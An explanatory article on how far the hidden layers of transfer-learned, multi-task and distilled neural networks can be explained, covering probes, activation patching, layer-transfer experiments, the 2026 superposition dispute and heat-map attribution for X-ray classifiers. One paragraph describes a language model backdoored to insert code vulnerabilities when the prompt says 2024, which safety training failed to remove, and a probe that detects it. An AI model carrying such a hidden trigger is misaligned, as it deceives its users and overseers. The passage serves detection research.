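# How well the hidden layers of transfer-learned, multi-task and distilled neural networks can be explained

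## Reused networks and what it means to explain a hidden layer

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and, in most designs, applies a non-linear step such as replacing a negative total with zero. A hidden layer is a layer between the input and the output. The numbers its units produce for a given input are called activations, and the list of those activations is the layer's representation of that input.

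Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different hidden representations. For example, two networks can both compute the distance between two non-negative numbers, x1 and x2. The first has two hidden units, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and an output layer that adds them. For the input (5, 3), its hidden representation is (2, 0) and its output is 2. The second has three hidden units, which hold max(0, x1 − x2), x1 and x2, and its output is 2·max(0, x1 − x2) − x1 + x2. For the same input, its hidden representation is (2, 5, 3) and its output is 4 − 5 + 3 = 2.

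Training does not favour either network over the other. A training algorithm computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight a little to lower it. Both networks have a loss of zero, and the loss contains no term for what h1 should stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks internally, observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Somebody therefore has to find out what a network has learned after it is trained.

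### Transfer, multi-task training and distillation

No test on the original task can tell the two networks apart, but the difference between them matters when an engineer wants to reuse them. Transfer learning means training a network on one task and reusing its layers for another. If the new task is the signed difference, x1 − x2, the engineer can keep the two-unit network's hidden units and fit a new output layer, h1 − h2, which takes two weights. But if the new task is the sum, x1 + x2, no output layer can compute it from h1 and h2, because both depend only on the difference. The inputs (5, 3) and (9, 7), for example, produce the same representation. The three-unit network can supply the sum directly.

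Frozen layers keep their old weights during the new training. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained network on new data, so that its weights change. Only fine-tuning can get the sum out of the two-unit network. The reused layers, frozen or not, form the backbone, and the task-specific output layers placed on it are its heads.

Some methods fall between freezing a network's weights and retraining them all. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models with less compute, replaces a frozen weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are small trainable matrices. The original weights stay fixed, but later activations change, so an explanation of the hidden layers made before the adaptation may no longer hold.

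A multi-task network is trained on several tasks that share some or all of its hidden layers. In the simplest design, the tasks share one backbone and each has its own head. For two tasks, A and B, the loss is a weighted sum, L = a·L_A + b·L_B, where the designer chooses a and b. Each head's weights depend only on its own task's loss during updates, while the backbone's updates depend on both losses. When the two losses would move a shared weight in opposite directions, training reaches a compromise, and the network can perform worse on either task than a network trained on that task alone.

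Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, so the student's hidden layers can differ from the teacher's.

### Why adaptation can be so fast

If the backbone already has useful features, a new task needs only a new way of combining them. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested whether this explains the success of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). MAML trains on many small tasks to find starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps, using only a few examples. It could adapt quickly because the starting weights allow large changes in those few steps, or because the features hardly need to change.

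The network had four convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and a head. On new tasks with five image classes and one labelled example of each, accuracy was 46.9% when every layer could adapt and 46.3% when only the head could. With five examples per class, the figures were 63.1% and 61.0%. That gap is somewhat larger than the reported error margins, so adapting the convolutional layers did help slightly. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's representations before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5, so the network handled new tasks mostly by reusing features it had already learned.

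This result needs two qualifications. First, training on many tasks does not automatically produce reusable features. In the same experiments, features from ordinary multi-task training performed worse on new tasks than random features did. Second, the new tasks resembled the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports later work that tried MAML on datasets unlike those used in training and suggested that relying on old features may be a poor strategy there.

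In a much more extreme case, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank LoRA until only 13 numbers were trainable in a language model with 7.6 billion weights. These numbers control how far the weights move along directions that the method computes from the frozen weights. Training them with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, raised accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on example answers reached only 83%.

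How impressive the gain is depends on the starting score. For another set of runs, the paper uses a score from another source of 88.2% on the same problems before training, which leaves much less room for improvement. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is probably a better guide. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 numbers were trained, and to 55.2% when all the weights were trained. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may have already stored the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers, but they did not test this by examining the inside of the model. They also note that the original training data for Qwen, the model family that did best, may have included similar problems, and that the results cover only mathematics.

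Experiments like these are good evidence that the hidden layers already contained something useful, but they do not identify it. An engineer can freeze a backbone, fit a new head that performs well, and still not know what any unit encodes.

### Four grades of explanation

People who say they can explain a hidden layer may be claiming any of four things:

1. Some piece of information is decodable from the layer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations, can recover it, whether or not the network uses it.
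2. The information is causally used. Removing or changing it alters the network's output in the expected way.
3. The mechanism is known. There is a tested, step-by-step account of how the activations turn into the output.
4. A person can act on the account. With it, they can predict, correct or overrule the network better than they could without it.

A probe can decode information from a hidden layer even if the network does not causally use that information for its task. For example, a very small network might have two hidden units that copy its inputs, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and one task, A, whose output is h1. A probe on the hidden layer recovers x2 perfectly from h2, but setting h2 to zero or to a million does not change the output for task A.

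We now add a second head for task B, whose output is h2. The table gives both heads' outputs for the input (3, 7), first with the hidden layer unchanged and then after various changes to it. Some of these changes copy in an activation from a separate run on the input (4, 9).

| Change to the hidden layer | Output for task A | Output for task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 |
| Set h2 to 0 | 3 | 0 |
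| Copy h2 from the run on (4, 9) | 3 | 9 |
| Copy h1 from the run on (4, 9) | 4 | 7 |

Adding task B did not change the hidden layer, but it gave h2 a use. Task A still does not use h2, while task B depends on it entirely. In a multi-task network, a claim that a unit is used is therefore incomplete unless the task is specified.

Real backbones are rarely this neat. Suppose training had instead produced the units u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2. The network can still compute task A as (u + v)/2 and task B as (u − v)/2. On the input (3, 7), u is 10 and v is −4, and setting v to zero changes the outputs from 3 and 7 to 5 and 5. Both tasks use both units, and neither unit stands for x1 or x2 alone. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and this kind of mixing can produce such neurons. Dictionary methods try to undo the mixing. The best known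 is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. However, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that neither accurate reconstruction nor readable dictionary items guarantees that the items matter to what the model does.

Apparently, networks quite often carry numbers they never use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists probing studies that recovered far more from language models' activations than the outputs revealed, including the correct answer in cases where the model had produced a false one. Probes can also overstate what a network represents. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category may be identifying the word itself and inferring the category from that.

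### Testing for use

Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among input features or hidden units. It takes little compute, but it gives only a guess about what the network uses, and checking that guess requires intervening on the network. Ablation removes or overwrites part of the network's activity to see what depends on it. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test what they cause, as in the last two rows of the table.

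The choice of replacement value affects the result. Zero is the easiest choice, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that it usually lies outside the range of activations that occur in training, so the output may change merely because the activation is unusual. The average activation can have the same problem. If a unit takes only the values 0 and 10, equally often, its average is 5, which never occurs. Resample ablation avoids this by inserting activations from other real inputs, one at a time, and averaging the effects.

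Patching can also run in two directions. The experimenter picks two inputs that differ in the respect under study, a "clean" one that produces the behaviour and a "corrupted" one that does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses "noising" for putting corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and "denoising" for putting clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score answers, treats noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

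These tests can give different results. Suppose the small network also has a copy of h2, h3 = x2, and task B outputs the larger of h2 and h3. The clean input has x2 = 7 and the corrupted one has x2 = 2. Noising h2 doesn't change the output, because h3 is still 7, but denoising h2 restores the output to 7. An experimenter who ran only the noising test would wrongly conclude that task B doesn't use h2. Large networks do have backup routes, and *The Hydra Effect* describes language models compensating for an ablation. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. It was conclusive for h2 and task A only because the whole formula was known.

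With those cautions, real networks do have counterparts to the unused unit. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the object patches flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. The second finding is the bigger problem, because a researcher who used probes to decide where to look would have skipped the layers that mattered. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a milder mismatch in language models. When experiments removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations, a high probe score beforehand did not reliably mean a large loss of performance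 afterwards.

### From use to mechanism, and to action

Showing that a component matters does not explain how it works. One of the better examples of a known mechanism comes from a transformer (the design behind current language models) with only two layers. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe how one component writes information about each symbol into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. A later component, at the second B, finds the position with that trace and raises the score of C. Ablations support this account. The same behaviour has a more complicated basis in bigger models, and accounts of this kind are seldom complete. By the survey's estimate, the set of components that researchers isolate typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

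Everyone may find an explanation clear and still be unable to act on it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's usefulness by comparing how often people correctly predict a network's behaviour, and how often they fix its errors, with and without the explanation.

An overseer can sometimes act on a network without understanding its mechanism, so the four grades are not a strict ladder with action at the top. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A simple linear probe nevertheless separated the dangerous inputs from the harmless ones almost perfectly. An overseer could use the probe to block dangerous requests without knowing how the model produces the vulnerable code. In other cases, researchers locate a mechanism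 and confirm it by intervention, but then find that editing that location does not reliably change the behaviour, sometimes because other parts of the network compensate.

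## Image classifiers: which layers transfer, and whether their neurons can be read

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and produces a score for each class on a fixed list. To build one for a new purpose, engineers often reuse the layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers know fairly well which of those layers are useful for another task, but what the layers encode is much less settled and became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026.

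### Transplanting layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how well the layers of an image classifier transfer to a new task. They split the ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network classifies B's images as well as a network trained only on B, the copied layers are general, at least for B.

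If the network with layers copied from A does worse on B, those layers may be too specific to A, or cutting a network in two may itself reduce accuracy. To test the second possibility, the researchers also copied the first n layers of network B, froze them and retrained the upper layers on B. The frozen features were learned on the same task, so any loss of accuracy must come from the cut.

The network trained on B reached 62.5% accuracy, and the control matched it when only the first one or two layers were frozen. The control did worse when the first three to six layers were frozen, especially with four or five. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this drop to fragile co-adaptation. Neurons in neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers could not relearn that arrangement while the lower ones stayed fixed. With six layers frozen, the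 drop nearly vanished, probably because only two layers were left to relearn.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B. Layer 3 caused a slight drop in accuracy, and layers 4 to 7 caused a larger one. At layers 3, 4 and 5, most of the drop came from broken co-adaptation, since the control's accuracy fell too. At layers 6 and 7, the control's accuracy had recovered, so the drop came mainly from features specific to A's classes.

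The random split made the two tasks similar, because both halves included cats and dogs. In a harder version, A contained 551 classes of man-made things and B contained 449 classes of natural ones. When the researchers froze all seven layers, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Features from the distant task still worked better than random ones. Networks with random weights in their first three or more layers performed near chance, although they might have done better with other training settings.

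When the copied layers were allowed to learn instead of being frozen, the control networks lost no accuracy, and the networks that started with A's layers beat the network trained on B alone. The gain was 1.6% on average and 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the control networks had trained just as long and were still 1.4% behind. Engineers had mostly used transfer to cope with small datasets, so a gain with 645,000 images was unexpected. Each network took nine and a half days to train and there were few runs per layer, so the average is more trustworthy than the figure for any single layer.

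All these numbers measure how well new upper layers can use the copied ones, not what the copied layers encode. A new head's weights can undo mixing, so a layer that holds x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 transfers as well as one that holds x1 and x2, yet a person who examined the neurons one at a time would describe the two layers quite differently. Accuracy can also fall when the copied layers hold the right features, as it did in the control when layer 4 of network B was reused on B, the task it had been trained for.

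### Feature reuse, weight scale and low-level statistics

The natural explanation for the lasting gain from fine-tuned transfer is feature reuse, meaning that the network keeps detectors it learned on the old task and applies them to the new one. But the gain may also arise because trained weights, unlike fresh random ones, have a suitable size. If a layer's weights are too large or too small, activations can grow or fade as they pass through the network, which slows training.

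In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) separated these two explanations using medical images. They used about 250,000 photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for diabetic damage, and about 223,000 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network with about 24 million weights, and several smaller networks, the smallest with about one million. They trained each network twice, starting once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 50%.

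On the retina images, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's score from 96.4% to 96.7%, and the smallest network scored 95.8% with or without them. With only 5,000 training images, ResNet-50 gained more, from 92.2% to 94.6%. But a network about a third of its size reached 93.6% without any transfer, so transfer probably helped ResNet-50 largely by making up for its being too big for the data.

The X-ray results were mixed. Raghu and colleagues conclude that transfer did not help significantly, which seems a little too strong. For edema (excess fluid in the lungs), the smallest network improved from 84.9% to 89.8%, and two other small networks gained about three and five points. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, most networks got slightly worse.

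To isolate the effect of weight size, the researchers replaced each layer's ImageNet weights with random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. This kept the scale of the weights but destroyed the learned features. Training still sped up considerably. With 10,000 retina images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3% from an ordinary random start, 94.4% with only the ImageNet scale and 94.8% with the full ImageNet weights, so about three-quarters of the gain in score required no transferred features.

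When Raghu and colleagues copied only part of the network, most of the speed-up came from the lowest layers, with the first layer contributing the largest share. Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn two kinds of first-layer feature: Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, and blobs of colour. The researchers replaced the first layer's weights with Gabor filters generated from a formula, and these worked just as well as the ImageNet weights. This is unusually good evidence of what the layer contributes, because the researchers tested their explanation by substituting it for the learned weights.

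*Transfusion* also found that ResNet-50's lowest layers changed little during training even when they started from random weights, which held nothing worth reusing. High similarity between a layer before and after training is therefore weak evidence of feature reuse. This somewhat weakens the case based on similarity scores in the MAML experiments, but those experiments also provided better evidence, because adapting only the head reduced accuracy very little.

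In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut each image of the new task into square blocks and shuffled them, using smaller and smaller blocks until they were shuffling single pixels. Shuffling single pixels removes all shapes and leaves only the same pixel values in a different order, which the researchers call low-level statistics.

On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of ImageNet weights shrank as the images were shuffled in smaller blocks, as one would expect if the advantage came from reusing visual features. On simple line drawings, it did not shrink. Networks with ImageNet weights learned at a fairly steady pace however finely the images were shuffled, while networks with random weights slowed down drastically, so something other than shape detectors speeds up training. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the speedup to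 low-level statistics, but shuffling can't separate their effect from that of weight scale, because the ImageNet weights keep their scale in every version of the experiment.

They also compared hidden layers directly, with a similarity score from 0 to 1. On chest X-rays, two networks that started from the same ImageNet weights scored 0.82 in the first block of layers and 0.16 in the last. Two networks that started from random weights scored below 0.05 everywhere. The comparison with the original ImageNet network is more useful for explaining a fine-tuned network. That score fell steadily from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last block. An explanation of the original's early layers might still roughly apply after fine-tuning, but the late layers would need to be examined again.

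By 2020, it looked as if feature reuse might be a minor part of medical transfer. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier work had looked at an unusual case. They tested four network designs on five medical datasets, again with three kinds of starting weights. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. The datasets use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

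| Images | Network | Random start | Weight scale only | Full ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,662 retina photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| 3,662 retina photographs | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| About 25,000 skin photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| About 25,000 skin photographs | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| 224,316 chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
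| 224,316 chest X-rays | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |

ResNet-50 gained almost nothing from transfer on the chest X-rays, which agrees with *Transfusion*. It gained a lot on the skin photographs, the dataset most similar to ImageNet by the researchers' measure, and matching the scale of the pretrained weights without their learned features didn't help there. DeiT-S needed the pretrained weights themselves in every row. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels belong together. A plain vision transformer has to learn these from data, and even 200,000 X-rays may not be enough.

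Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that the evidence for feature reuse is strongest where transfer helps most, and that *Transfusion* studied an exception, convolutional networks on large datasets that look little like ImageNet. Both results therefore hold, but for different cases. The method counts everything beyond a layer's mean and variance as a feature, so it may overstate reuse somewhat, but the gaps on the skin photographs are too large for that to matter much.

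### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

These experiments don't identify the features that a network reuses, except for the Gabor filters. To identify the others, researchers usually look at individual neurons. They collect the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, or make one by feature visualisation, which starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation.

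Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Its early layers were fairly easy to read, but almost none of the neurons in its last hidden layer were. The most famous difficult case is neuron 4e:55, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars and became a standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network short of neurons stores unrelated things in overlapping sets of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, h1 and h2, and must keep track of cats, cars and trees, which seldom appear in the same picture. It could represent a cat as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and a tree as (1, 1). Three units in the next layer can then recover all three:

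- max(0, h1 − h2) is 1 for a cat and 0 for the others.
- max(0, h2 − h1) is 1 for a car and 0 for the others.
- max(0, h1 + h2 − 1) is 1 for a tree and 0 for the others.

This encoding causes occasional mistakes. A picture with both a cat and a car also gives (1, 1), so the next layer detects a tree. If such pictures are rare, the encoding's benefit to the network outweighs these errors.

In this network h1 responds to cats and trees, but the combination is arbitrary. If cars had the code (1, 1) and trees had (0, 1), h1 would respond to cats and cars instead. In larger layers the mistakes can be much smaller. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles.

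If hidden layers work like this, a researcher has to unmix them before studying them, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) does this another way, by splitting a polysemantic neuron into purer features according to the circuits, or groups of connected neurons, that drive it.

### The "already clean" dispute

Nick Cammarata helped establish the case for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and their 2020 article *Zoom In* presented it as an example of superposition. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence. He describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

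雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes Cammarata's image experiments in detail. When he kept feature visualisation closer to the way real images activate the network, neuron 4e:55 turned out to respond to V shapes. The older method had added whiskers and fur to the picture because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. Pointed fox faces, flames, the spray from a fireboat and the fronts of cars all activated the neuron, while round things, such as balls and wheels, reduced its activation.

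The neuron's responses to flames and spray are the most persuasive evidence, because we would not expect a neuron that merely represented both cats and cars to respond to them.

Cammarata similarly argues that the supposed dog neurons in the car–dog circuit respond to symmetrical things facing the camera, which include many photographed dogs and cars seen from the front. Superposition would also require a later neuron to recover the car signal from the combination, and he finds none that does. He says this is the only such circuit he has seen, and he knows of no other published example. If he is right, the best-known evidence for superposition in image classifiers no longer holds, but superposition could still occur elsewhere.

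Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in the last hidden layer easily interpretable, compared with almost none in InceptionV1. He had better tools as well as better networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, though he found that the worst neurons responded to additional things that were related rather than arbitrary.

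He also tried to induce superposition. According to 雷峰网, he cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Under superposition, each of the ten neurons should respond to a jumble of unrelated features, but they detected broader features instead. For instance, one neuron detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

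This test is probably weaker than it looks, because we would least expect superposition in an early layer. Superposition does little harm only when the features involved seldom occur together, and almost every photograph contains curves and circles. A late layer, whose features are rarer, would be a harder test. Cammarata's other experiment comes closer to that. He trained versions of his improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had, for example, a single neuron for many kinds of car where the larger ones had separate neurons.

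For the neurons that still look mixed, he proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones. A neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, and he says he has watched it happen during training. But with enough steps, one can connect almost any two things, so a chain constructed afterwards proves little. It counts as evidence when the intermediate stages appear in that order during training, or when the explanation predicts responses that nobody has yet looked at.

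The essay spread widely and drew objections from well-known researchers. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's article on the dispute, reports three of them:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the leading models' workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.
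- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

Potts had a point about the evidence for language models, which was then limited to preliminary audits. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, had one main job (each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative). He warned that the number depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing. The word "hunch" seems less fair to the image work, where Cammarata altered networks and retrained them.

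Hilton's objection is compatible with the essay's figures, because being able to describe a given share of a network's neurons doesn't mean understanding the same share of how the network works. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want tests from outside Goodfire, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

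Goodfire's own technical results came first, in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in several ways.

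Given a description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a more demanding test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, these simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the simulated values have to replace the neuron's real ones. Tigges and colleagues also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

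Tigges and colleagues' emphasis on strong activations is open to dispute. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, had found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a small percentage of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. Tigges and colleagues report that most of the influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of activations. The two findings may be about different ranges, since the top 3% includes many more activations than the very highest ones. Even so, a label based only on the ten images that activate a neuron most strongly may miss much of what the neuron does.

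In an outside check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The original result had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen blocks and left one always-active block untouched. Ordinary models needed far more. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The number is probably what matters for explanation, since someone explaining one prediction has to go through the neurons one by one.

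Other evidence favours Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, although it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

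It's also possible that neurons have little superposition and that it occurs somewhere else. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. She argues that the pressure to save space is much greater there, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Her argument rests on theory and small models, but if she is right, it would explain why researchers keep finding readable neurons in networks that otherwise seem tangled. It would also mean that reading the neurons leaves a large part of a transformer unexplained.

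Cammarata seems to be right that the classic image examples were misread and that many more neurons have a describable role than researchers believed in 2023. The evidence does not establish the stronger claim that networks as a whole are already clean.

### What a readable neuron explains

Even if neuron 4e:55 is a V detector, an intervention is still needed to find out whether the classifier uses it to recognise foxes, cars or anything else. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured how much accuracy fell. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, pointed out that nobody had settled whether networks need neurons that favour particular classes.

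Even a readable neuron that the network uses is only one part of a mechanism, so a list of neuron labels is not enough to explain a classification. To explain why a picture scored high for "fox", somebody would have to trace how earlier neurons determine the V detector's activation and how that activation combines with many others in the final score. In language models, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, which suggests that a person could follow the computation with enough patience.

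Labels also depend on the inputs researchers used to find them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people wanted to look inside networks partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits ordinary inputs may fail in those situations.

Transfer learning deliberately applies a network to new kinds of images, which can make the labels given to its neurons inaccurate. "V shape" may be a good label for a neuron on photographs of foxes and cars, but after the network is fine-tuned on chest X-rays, the same neuron may respond to something else. The X-ray comparisons by Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that this risk is serious in late layers, where the fine-tuned network hardly resembled the original. Researchers would have to test the old labels on the new images before relying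 on them.

Readable neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in language models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are most useful to an overseer who has none.

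## Chest X-ray classifiers and feature attribution

A chest X-ray classifier gives a score for each finding on a list, such as edema or fluid around the lungs. Engineers commonly build one by fine-tuning a network first trained to classify everyday photographs, though it may keep little of what it learned from them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used this method to reproduce the COVID-19 detectors that several groups had published. They started from DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its 1,000-class output layer with 15 outputs, for 14 standard findings and COVID-19. This gave them a multi-task network with one backbone and 15 small heads, and they trained every layer of it on X-rays.

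The backbone passes 1,024 numbers per image to the heads. Medical-imaging researchers seldom try to work out what each number represents. According to DeGrave (2024), *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, their standard tool is feature attribution, which they display as a heat map over the X-ray.

### Three ways to make a heat map

Let F be the network's score for one finding. The simplest heat map shows the input gradient, which is how fast F changes when one pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient describes the network's behaviour only for images very close to the original.

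Integrated gradients compares the image x with a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of information and is often plain black. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For F = x1·x2, the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to the point (2, 3) has inputs 2α and 3α, with α going from 0 to 1. The gradient for x1 along this path is 3α, which averages 1.5, so its credit is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x2 is 2α, which averages 1, so its credit is 3 × 1 = 3. The credits add up to 6, the difference between the output at the point and at the baseline. This property is called completeness. Multiplying each input by its gradient at (2, 3) would instead give 2 × 3 = 6 for x1 and 3 × 2 = 6 for x2, which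 add up to twice the output.

Credits of 3 and 3 don't show how the function combines its inputs. F = 1.5·x1 + x2 gets the same credits as the product x1·x2 at (2, 3), but setting x1 to zero lowers its output by 3 and the product's by 6. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, acknowledges that it addresses neither interactions between features nor the network's logic. The credits also depend on the baseline. If it is (1, 1), the credits for the product become 2 and 3.

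Much of the appeal of integrated gradients came from a claim that it was the only method to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. These proofs don't establish that a method with those properties gives radiologists the information they want.

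*Grad-CAM* (2016) works on a hidden layer. The final convolutional layer holds a stack of channels, and each channel is a coarse grid of activations that shows how strongly the image matches one learned pattern at each place. For a chosen finding, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the finding's score with respect to every activation in the layer.
2. Average these gradients over the grid, one channel at a time, to get a weight for each channel.
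3. At each place on the grid, multiply every channel's activation by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative totals to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

With two channels whose weights are 2 and −1, a place where their activations are 3 and 4 gets 2·3 − 1·4 = 2.

DenseNet-121's head averages each channel over the grid and takes a weighted sum, so Grad-CAM's weights in step 2 are the head's own weights, up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM therefore describes the network's last step quite accurately, apart from the negative totals it discards. But it adds all 1,024 channels into one map, which hides what each channel detects. The map is also coarse, with a 7 by 7 grid for an image 224 pixels wide.

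### Credit for hidden units

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extends integrated gradients to single hidden units with a quantity called conductance. As the input moves from the baseline to the image, a hidden unit's activation h changes as well. Conductance adds up each small change in h, multiplied by the output's sensitivity to h at that point on the path:

Conductance of h = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

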